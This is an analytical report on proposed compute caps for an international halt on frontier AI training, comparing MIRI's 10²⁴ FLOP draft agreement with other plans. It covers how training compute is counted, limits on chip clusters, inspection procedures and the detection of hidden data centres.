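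The other two tests can be stricter than the compute limit. A mixture-of-experts model with 10¹² parameters, built in the same proportions as DeepSeek-V3 and trained on as much text, would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This is half that limit, but any larger model would fail the parameter test, unless PauseAI meant to count only the parameters active for each token. Developers can now exceed GPT-4 with much less compute than OpenAI used, so the third test, which limits ability, probably forbids more than the other two put together. It also raises again the difficulty of judging a model's ability before it exists. As a supplement to a numerical limit, it is useful because it gives regulators a reason to stop a small run that everyone expects to produce a very capable model.

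PauseAI would allow training above these limits if developers could guarantee that the system was safe. In practice this is close to a ban, because nobody can currently give such a guarantee, and PauseAI accepts that it may never be possible. The proposal does not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

Al Ramiah and colleagues say compute thresholds have the advantage of building on existing policy, including the EU AI Act, which uses 10²⁵ as its threshold for systemic risk. They don't derive their own 10²⁵ cap from a model or a forecast. Governments can agree more easily on a familiar number, but European lawmakers chose 10²⁵ to decide who should test models and report incidents, and it may be much too high or too low for a ban.

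### MIRI's reasons for 10²⁴

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has explained its choice of cap in more detail than anyone else. It starts with the value that a cap would destroy. It aims to let the world have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe, and a cap that is lower than necessary would lose some of that value. To limit the loss, its proposed agreement allows existing models and invites exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

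The halt would still have large drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues think it might have to last for decades. They say their agreement would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI, give up the American lead in the technology, and cause losses to industry and financial markets. Users would keep the models they had, with modest improvements, because companies could go on adapting old models with up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training. DeepSeek seems to have used more than that to turn DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The difference between rough estimates of the two models' training compute is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the limit.

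MIRI's second consideration is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or even a model that can do AI research by itself. Researchers have tried to estimate this from scaling laws in two ways. Some have estimated how much compute a model would need before its output became indistinguishable from human work. Others have tried to show that compute predicts scores on a benchmark, and then that the benchmark reflects what a model can do in real use. The second step is notoriously difficult. Both approaches are also limited because scaling laws assume that methods and data stay fixed.

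MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible during a halt, if the research restrictions worked and progress on methods and data had visibly stopped. Governments would therefore have to choose the first cap when they know least, and could choose better some years into the pause. MIRI says it isn't tied to its figures and that negotiators should study them much more closely.

MIRI's proposed agreement depends both on the 10²⁴ FLOP limit being low enough for the methods that exist when it starts and on nobody secretly finding much more efficient ones. Inspectors would watch runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to check that developers used only methods from before the agreement. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not be monitored, so somebody could train a model there with a method discovered in secret. MIRI is assuming that no such discovery would reduce the compute needed for a superintelligence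 to 10²² FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. That seems a fairly safe assumption for the first years of an agreement. Large hidden clusters are a more immediate threat, because their owners could ignore all the thresholds, as MIRI acknowledges.

Third, MIRI believes that current models may be close to some of the dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. There were anecdotes of AI speeding up work inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced plans for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Tests of models are unreliable, partly because evaluators may not draw out everything a model can do, so the danger could be closer than it appears. MIRI is especially concerned about AI that can do AI research. If many people had such a system, inspectors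 could no longer verify a ban on research by tracking researchers.

This is the main reason the cap is below the frontier. MIRI didn't think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research by itself within a couple of years, in which case a cap at the frontier would leave almost no margin. If the best models were clearly harmless, governments could allow a few more years of growth before stopping.

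The last consideration is caution. MIRI wants to err on the low side because the harm from too high a cap could be irreversible. This supports a low cap but doesn't determine how low, because a smaller number would always be safer. MIRI doesn't go much lower because of the first consideration, the value of AI, and some practical ones. It set the monitoring threshold at 10²² so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, since a single H100 would need nearly ten months of continuous training to reach it. A higher cap would be easier to enforce, but MIRI decided not to give this much weight.

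MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows for a delay of one or two years between the proposal and the agreement taking effect. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, but believes the true rate is higher. Even at threefold, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP after two years what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁴. That is more than the compute used to train either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, both of which Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier. A new model trained just within the cap might therefore be about as good as the better open models of 2025, even though the cap is far below the compute used to train Grok 4.

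MIRI's choice of 10²⁴ is a judgement call, and it could have defended 3 × 10²³ or 3 × 10²⁴ with the same arguments. The case for a cap near 10²⁴ is strongest if one accepts the third consideration. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is still several large steps away would have reason to prefer Aguirre's approach, which combines a high cap with strict rules beneath it, and to lower the cap if the evidence changed.

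### Bans without a number

Some campaigners call for a ban without specifying a compute cap. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Scher and colleagues quote the statement and offer their proposed agreement as a description of how such a prohibition could work.

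People who disagree about whether the cap should be 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP can all sign a demand like this, and better training methods won't make it obsolete. But a developer can't tell from it which training runs would be illegal. Miotti's treaty would combine a compute cap with an outright ban on human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they took. The ban would cover a dangerous model trained with 10²³ FLOP, which a compute cap alone would miss.

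The outright ban then depends on definitions, and the advocates' definitions differ. Miotti counts a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human performance in "most or all domains", while Scher and colleagues reserve the word for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An AI that was better than people at most things but bad at a few would meet only the first definition. Human-level AI is even harder to define. Miotti's test is human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet it. Aguirre doubts that any existing definition of AGI would let everyone agree on whether it had arrived, so he uses the compute cap for superintelligence and leaves AGI to regulators and the courts.

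## What counts towards the cap

A compute cap avoids the need to define superintelligence, but its drafters still have to define what one operation is, where a training run begins and ends, and which of a developer's other calculations belong to the run. Sensible definitions can produce counts that differ by a factor of two, which is enough to make the same model legal under one rule and illegal under another. A miscount could have grave consequences because, under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would assume that anyone who trained above its limits without permission was trying to build a superintelligence.

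The most detailed counting rules come from work on reporting thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should count compute towards the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them (European Commission, *General FAQ*). *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) sets out principles meant to stop developers from lowering the count without using less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) covers techniques that make models more capable for the same training compute, and suggests how a threshold could account for them. All of this work addresses laws that require developers to test and report, so its answers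 don't always suit a ban.

### Training runs and post-training

Article II of MIRI's draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also covers self-play, in which a model learns by competing against copies of itself, and large searches for the best training settings if they update parameters. New learning algorithms would also count, whatever they are called, but improving a prompt would not, because that doesn't change the parameters.

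Post-training has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. The draft also counts all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so governments can't realistically prevent their use, but they can prevent large modifications. A single cumulative cap wouldn't work for these models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even the slightest fine-tuning would produce a model at 38 times the limit.

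California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar second threshold. It would have treated a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a new model if someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Among the eight international plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's bans post-training above a set amount of compute.

The draft is unclear about which models its post-training limit covers. Its text bans every post-training run above 10²³ FLOP, but according to the commentary, the limit is meant for models from before the agreement. It's also unclear whether the limit applies to each run separately or to the total across successive runs on one model. Two runs of 8 × 10²² FLOP would each be within the limit, though together they could change the model about as much as a prohibited single run of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

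This matters because some developers already work this way. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models made by further training open-weight ones, describes building each generation on checkpoints from the last, until the original model matters little. A running total of training compute for each model would settle the question. Inspectors could keep one for runs above the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, which developers would have to declare anyway.

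### Number formats

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a rule has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as one operation or half of one.

Scher and colleagues count the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. They don't define "equivalent", but their definition of an H100-equivalent multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits. By that measure, a 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit operations, and an 8-bit operation equals half a 16-bit operation. A run of 6 × 10²³ operations would then count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic, which is over the cap, and as 6 × 10²³ in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

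High-precision operations therefore count extra towards the cap, while low-precision operations still count in full. If 8-bit operations counted half as much as 16-bit ones, a developer who switched from 16 bits to 8 could do twice as many under the same cap. That would effectively raise the cap if the model learned nearly as much from each operation.

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This gives the same total as MIRI's rule when training uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and a lower total when it uses 32-bit numbers. Under either rule, an inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long also needs to know the number format to calculate the total.

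A cap defined only in floating-point operations may leave a gap, because chips can also calculate with integers. A cap should count operations of any type, as Heim and Koessler do. Executive Order 14110 also covered both, using the phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

A treaty could instead give each format a weight that reflects how much a model learns from one operation in that format. Suppose a 4-bit multiplication counts as 0.7, an 8-bit one as 1, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 32-bit one as 1.3. Then 9 × 10²³ operations would count as 1.08 × 10²⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic, which is over the cap, but as 9 × 10²³ in 8-bit, which is under it. Researchers would find the right weights by training the same model in several formats and comparing how well each version predicted text.

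Such weights would track ability better than counting either operations equally or bits. But developers often mix formats within a run and would have to record how much of each they used. The weights would also go out of date as people got better at training in low precision, and every revision would change which runs were legal. Counting operations equally is cruder but easier to check. If the true weights are similar to those above, its error between 8-bit and 16-bit training is about 20%, which is small compared with the amounts at stake in some other disputes about counting.

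### Generated outputs and synthetic data

Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate outputs, to grade them and to update the parameters. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, write the total as

total compute = generation + updates + grading

and argue that the total alone says little about what a training run did. They trained small language models on mathematics problems with a fixed budget of FLOP, and varied how they divided it. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the runs that scored best spent about 72% of the budget on updates when simple rules graded the answers. When a second model graded the reasoning step by step, the best runs spent only about 44% on updates. A rule that counted only updates would miss more than a quarter of the compute in the first case and more than half in the second. These are small experiments with one family of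 models, so the shares at the frontier could be quite different.

Some researchers count only the compute used for updates. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, compares training methods by their cumulative "update FLOPs", which exclude generation. This measure is reasonable for comparing how efficiently methods learn from their data, but a cap based on it would leave out much of the training compute.

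Generating outputs for a model to train on is hard to classify because it is a form of inference done for the purpose of training. Ansari found that no existing threshold law imposes duties on inference, so calling generation "inference" could remove it from the count. MIRI's definition seems to include it, since a process that optimises parameters by reinforcement learning needs outputs to score. But if the developer generates the same outputs a month earlier and saves them for later training, a literal reading of the definition excludes those operations, because generating them doesn't optimise anything.

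The European Commission avoids this problem by looking at what the compute is for. Its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model), even if the developer discards some of that data. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those 10. The Commission doesn't list reinforcement learning among its examples, but the same reasoning applies to the outputs a model generates during reinforcement learning.

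Whether the compute used for grading counts is less clear. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs, but doesn't mention the compute used to run one. Its general rule suggests that this compute should count, and there can be a lot of it. For *Thomson*, checking the facts in each long answer required several calls to a judge model.

Synthetic data that anyone can download doesn't count under the guidelines, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Casper and colleagues also exempt free public resources, whose origins are often poorly documented and which give every developer the same head start. They suggest an exception for anything the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example within six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and start its count again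 from zero. A cap would need this exception even more than a reporting threshold does. (Whether to add the compute that trained the model which generated the data is a further dispute: the Commission leaves it out, while Casper and colleagues include it.)

### A worked example

Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer pre-trains a new model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, then applies reinforcement learning, which uses another 3 × 10²³ FLOP to generate outputs. The model exceeds the cap if generating those outputs counts towards it.

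Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it. Training on every output would therefore take another 9 × 10²³ FLOP, putting the model well over the cap under any rule that counts post-training. Suppose instead that the developer trains only on the best tenth of the outputs, which takes 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and that a simple program grades them using almost no compute.

| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Against a cap of 10²⁴ |
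|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8.0 × 10²³ | Under |
| All parameter updates | 8.9 × 10²³ | Under |
| Updates, plus generating the outputs that the developer kept | 9.2 × 10²³ | Under |
| Updates, plus generating all the outputs | 1.19 × 10²⁴ | Over |

The Commission's rule gives the last row. The discarded outputs make the difference, even though the model never trained on them.

MIRI's draft leaves two points unclear, and the answer depends on them. If the post-training limit of 10²³ applies to new models, the reinforcement learning uses nearly four times the limit when generation is counted and just under the limit when it isn't. If the limit applies only to old models, the developer has done two training runs, of 8 × 10²³ and 3.9 × 10²³, which are legal separately but not if their compute is added together.

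Measurement errors can matter as much as the rule. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, partly because developers may have to make them before training ends. This does little harm if the only consequence is a duty to report. Under a cap of 10²⁴, however, a developer could report 9.2 × 10²³ in good faith and have used 1.2 × 10²⁴. To be sure that nobody exceeded the cap, inspectors would have to refuse any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²³, which would rule out the pre-training in this example before any reinforcement learning.

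### Abandoned and repeated work

Developers train many models that they never release, because some runs fail and others are trials to find good settings. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute that a project spends on the way to the finished system, including discarded branches. The Commission leaves out experiments that help only through what people learn from them. If a run fails after 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the developer restarts from scratch and finishes with 8 × 10²³, the total is 1.4 × 10²⁴ under Casper and colleagues' rule and 8 × 10²³ under the Commission's. MIRI's draft has no provision for failed runs, but it limits each training run, so both attempts would probably be legal.

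The narrower count seems right for a cap meant to limit what one model can do, because nothing from the failed run remains in the final parameters. The run does add to knowledge of how to train better, which MIRI would deal with separately by restricting research. If those restrictions didn't work, there would be more reason to limit the whole project.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a more formal test. It counts every digital computation that could have changed the model's output if its result had been different. These computations form a graph that stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. Suppose a developer trains ten versions with 2 × 10²³ FLOP each. If a person picks the best, only the chosen version counts. If a program picks it, the other nine runs also affected the result with no human decision in between, so the total appears to be 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

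Both this test and the Commission's research exemption depend on human involvement. Neither clearly applies when an AI system reads the results of failed experiments and plans the next ones. A company that has automated its research might therefore have to count compute that a competitor with human researchers could leave out. That may be desirable in a pause meant to prevent AI from doing AI research, but it would be better to choose such a rule deliberately.

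Chips have limited memory, so developers often delete intermediate results during a training run and recalculate them when the training algorithm needs them. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises the operation count from 6ND to about 8ND, a third more. The Commission excludes the repeated operations, while Casper and colleagues include them. Scher and colleagues define FLOP by the operations "done", which suggests that they would include them too. For a pre-training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, full recomputation would bring the total to 1.07 × 10²⁴. The repeats add nothing to what the model learns, so excluding them makes sense in principle, but a device that counted operations on the chip would need some way to recognise them.

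### Merged, extended and fine-tuned models

Developers can also make a new model by averaging the parameters of two others. Averaging takes almost no compute, and it may not count as a training run under MIRI's definition because it involves no search or learning. The European Commission adds the compute used to train the original parameters, so a model merged from two models of 6 × 10²³ FLOP each would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

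Adding the training compute of two models counts some of it twice if both were built from the same base model. Suppose the base model took 5 × 10²³ operations to train and each of the two then received 10²³ more. Adding their totals gives 1.2 × 10²⁴, but the developer performed only 7 × 10²³ operations. Aguirre's graph gives the lower figure because each computation appears in it once.

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new, untrained parameters and then training it further. The Commission again counts the earlier training. Pistillo and Villalobos think this is not enough, because an enlarged model can match one trained from scratch while using 20–76% less compute in total. They would lower the threshold for enlarged models accordingly. The largest saving would reduce MIRI's cap to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP for these models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the figures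 come mostly from small models, in experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. Adjusting the threshold for one efficient technique also makes it hard to justify ignoring the others, and adjusting for them all would turn the compute count into an estimate of the model's ability.

Their proposal for fine-tuning is to ignore it until it exceeds 15% of the model's original training compute. They want to spare the huge number of people who make small changes to existing models. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. The 15% comes from a scaling law in which loss falls with the 0.15th power of compute. They take a 2% fall in loss as the smallest improvement that one can reliably detect, and the extra compute needed for it is

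0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more, which they round up.

This figure is sensitive to the exponent. With the value of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020, it becomes about 50%. The calculation also assumes that fine-tuning improves a model only as much as extra pre-training would, which is doubtful for reinforcement learning. And the rule still leaves open whether to count the compute used to generate outputs. In the worked example, updates alone come to 11% of pre-training compute, so they wouldn't count, but updates and generation together come to 49%, which would count and put the model over the cap.

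### Exemptions

Scher and colleagues admit that their broad definition of AI might include spellcheckers and image recognition. A model that finds tumours in scans would therefore fall under the cap unless it were exempted. They would let the agreement's technical body grant exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exempt project could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or could expect approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Each member of the executive council, at first only the United States and China, could veto an exemption. An earlier version of the proposal, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required a two-thirds vote of the council.

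The draft doesn't define these fields. "Medical technology" could mean the tumour detector or a general language model with extra training on medical texts, which could do a great deal besides medicine. Biology is especially awkward to exempt because some of the biological models subject to the lower threshold in Executive Order 14110 are also useful for developing drugs.

Defining the exemption by the range of tasks would be safer than defining it by subject. *Keep the Future Human* calls a system narrow if its developers specifically designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. The tumour detector and most driving systems would meet that definition, but the medical language model probably wouldn't.

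Most safety evaluations need no exemption, because testing a model doesn't change its parameters. Evaluators would need one if they train the model further, for example to find out what a malicious user could turn it into. Casper and colleagues would also subtract the compute used for any work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, as long as the work doesn't also make the model more capable. They accept that developers may pass off other work as safety work, so they would require a written justification that auditors can check.

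Exempting compute used for safety is sensible for a reporting threshold, because it removes a reason to skimp on safety. It is riskier under a cap, because the same reinforcement learning can make a model more honest and better at science, and developers would have a strong incentive to label as much of it as possible "safety". MIRI's procedure is slower, but developers must ask for approval before training starts, so inspectors can reject a doubtful claim before the model exists.

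## Turning the cap into limits on chips

Inspectors can count a developer's operations only on chips they know about. They can't watch every chip, and even a small cluster will pass any cap if it runs for long enough, so some proposals also require clusters above a set speed or size to be open to inspectors. Smaller clusters are exempt because they would take impractically long to reach the cap.

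### How large an unmonitored cluster can be

Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. At full 16-bit speed, that many H100s do

16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 86,400 ≈ 1.37 × 10²¹ FLOP per day

At full utilisation, the cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. At 40% utilisation, it would do 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per day and reach them in 18 days and five years.

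An unmonitored cluster can therefore easily pass the monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. They call reaching the cap "somewhat impractical", which is fair today because a model that took two years to train would be obsolete before it was finished. That might be less true during a long pause, when a model that took two or even five years could still be worth having because nobody else would be allowed to train a better one.

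The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP has less protection. Sixteen H100s would reach it in 73 days at full speed, or in six months at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to come down, for example to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double these times. But smaller clusters are harder for inspectors to find.

A plan with a higher cap can exempt much larger clusters. Sixteen H100s would need about 2,000 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, even at full speed.

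The limit also needs a definition of a cluster. Under the draft agreement, chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so ordinary computers don't become a cluster just by being online. President Biden's executive order used a narrower definition. It covered single data centres with 100-gigabit networking, according to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article from the law firm Fenwick.

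Because the limit is set at 16 H100-equivalents, the total computing speed it allows doesn't rise as chips improve. Seven of Google's recent chips, for example, would already exceed it. The limit would affect few private owners, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Spreading training over many small sites weakens any limit on cluster size. Barnett's first suggested remedy is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets such a limit at 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. If a memory limit weren't enough, Barnett says, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, but they would then have to track chips more intrusively.

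### Speed limits in other plans

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, the two plans with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, also limit computing speed. The figures below for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

| Plan | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | Approximate number of H100s | What happens above it | Time to reach the plan's cap at this speed |
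|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | Declared site, monitoring | 5 years |
| A Narrow Path | 10¹⁷ | 100 | Regulation | 790 years |
| Keep the Future Human | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | Regular permission to keep computing | 79 years |
| A Narrow Path | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | Prohibition | 8 years |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | Prohibition, for inference only | — |

The lower speed limits in the two plans are much stricter than a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP requires. They make more sense as protection for the plans' lower thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster just under the limit in *A Narrow Path* would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but one just under Aguirre's limit would need less than ten months. A developer willing to wait could therefore pass Aguirre's registration threshold without needing permission to compute.

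The upper limits in Koopmanschap and Barten's table look similar but have different effects. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* applies the 10²⁰ limit to running an AI, so it doesn't restrict training speed. If the 10¹⁹ limit in *A Narrow Path* covers training clusters, it restricts developers far more than the plan's training cap does. The largest permitted cluster would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days and 1.3 × 10²⁶ in a year. A developer could still repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run in about 110 days, but a run as large as Grok 4's would take about four years.

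Both speed limits are ambiguous until someone specifies the number format, because 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is about 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but only 5,000 in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues' H100-equivalent avoids this problem because it adjusts for the number of bits.

### How a permitted run would work

The draft agreement gives each country 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared sites. Within the same period, the country must give the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections, a register of the chips, including their location, type and quantity. It must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

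Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their hardware to larger sites and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. This would keep the number of sites manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to run about 100 H100s. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

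A developer training a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the cap, on 1,000 H100s at one of these sites would need about 15 days at 40% utilisation. Before the run starts, the developer's government has to report it to the Coalition Technical Body. The report has to include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff can examine the data under supervision, and the site logs their access. They can refuse the run if they can't see enough of the data.

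Inspectors representing the United States and China then check the code at the site. The code may use only techniques on an approved list, including those for the model's design, the training algorithm and the way the developer selects or generates data. An unlisted technique would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Both countries' inspectors have to approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes.

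Once training begins, the developer can make small changes that the technical body approved in advance, but must report them. The body can ask for copies of the partly trained and finished models. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can halt the run, or every run of that kind, until it decides that training can safely continue. Inspectors can therefore act on a model's abilities as well as its compute, although they would rely on tests that can miss dangers.

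Inspectors also have to check the FLOP estimate. Counting chips and hours isn't enough, because at full speed the 1,000 H100s could do about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 15 days, which is over the cap. Inspectors would have to know how heavily the chips were used and for what. The draft suggests cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result.

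The same methods would have to distinguish training from inference, since most large data centres would keep running existing models. The technical body could make the two easier to tell apart by restricting the speed of the chips or of the connections between them. If it still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Barnett notes that this would sacrifice the economic benefits of inference. Better monitoring would therefore preserve more of those benefits, as well as making a pause more secure.

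AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside data-centre staff could make unapproved training extremely hard to hide. It compares hiding such training to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller seeing it. The claim seems plausible for declared sites, where inspectors can question employees and examine the hardware, but on-site inspection doesn't help with sites the inspectors don't know about.

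The earlier version of the agreement, on the If Anyone Builds It website, was less strict with developers. A training run could go ahead if the inspecting agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. Governments could appeal against excessive delays. The earlier version had no list of approved methods and didn't require written approval at the site. The agency would also have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas the later draft has the technical body share it with the United States and China.

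The later procedure is safer, because an overworked inspectorate can't approve a dangerous run by failing to answer. But it also gives each of two rivals a veto over medium-sized training runs in the other's territory, and access to information about how the other's companies work. Either government could use the veto to hold up a harmless commercial project. A deadline for giving reasons, with no automatic approval if it is missed, might prevent some of this without letting unexamined runs go ahead.

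Aguirre would have the hardware do much of the inspectors' work. In Keep the Future Human, a "governor" licenses a set amount of training or inference. Once that runs out, the chips need a new licence to continue, so the governor can stop a run by withholding it. The chips could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute that went into a model. This would suit a compute cap well, because the chips would count the total as they worked.

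Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms secure enough to resist covert attacks by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They are optimistic that governments could then add these mechanisms to existing chips within another one to two years, if they were already tracking those chips. A pause that began before then would have to rely on people at the site.

### Finding undeclared data centres

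Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three problems. Governments have to stop monitored chips from being used for forbidden work, make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. They conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first of these to become intractable as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

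They find that facilities that aren't deliberately concealed are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much less so below that. A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual on such a small building and visible by satellite. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling looks like that of many commercial buildings, and at 100, nothing distinctive is visible from outside.

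Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and governments could realistically investigate that many. But a facility of 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions.

The figure of 10,000 is rough. Koopmanschap and Barten take it from a single analysis, in which a computer program examined satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is too few to show where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites by combining satellite images with sales records and informants. However, Scher and colleagues also think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They aren't sure about those with 1,000,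 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

To compare these sizes with the proposed caps, one has to choose how long a run lasts. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s do

10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time needs only about 325.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Approximate power (megawatts) | Proposals |
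|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.3 | Miotti's treaty, Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁵ | 3,250 | 3 | PauseAI, Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 325 | A Narrow Path, Keep the Future Human |

Low caps are therefore much harder to enforce by looking for buildings. Only the caps of 10²⁷ are clearly above the point where detection becomes unreliable. A developer could exceed any of the others in a facility that satellites would probably miss, and a slower run would need even fewer chips. About 80 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in a year. MIRI chose 10²⁴ out of caution, which makes its cap safer if everyone obeys it but easier to break in secret.

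According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, neither Aguirre nor Al Ramiah and colleagues include measures for finding hidden facilities. The omission matters less for Aguirre's cap, since a data centre with 325,000 H100s is very hard to miss. Enforcing a cap of 10²⁵ requires some way of finding clusters a hundredth of that size.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a facility. Koopmanschap and Barten say governments can't fully rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s could do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 300 times MIRI's cap. A higher cap would reduce this problem, but only a cap near the top of the proposed range would be too high for such a site to exceed.

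Governments could also use sales records to look for missing chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

This bound on hidden compute is very loose, because a million missing H100s could do 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than any of the proposed caps. One owner is unlikely to hold all the missing chips in secret, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about one in every 3,000 of them. Sales records could help rule out a hidden project on the scale of a leading AI company, but they would have to be almost perfect to rule out a run just above MIRI's cap.

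### Tracking chips from the factory

Governments wouldn't have to search for a building if they already knew where its chips had gone. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored site. Tracking works the same way whether the site holds 20 chips or 200,000. If tracking worked perfectly, governments would need to search for hidden facilities only once, when the agreement began.

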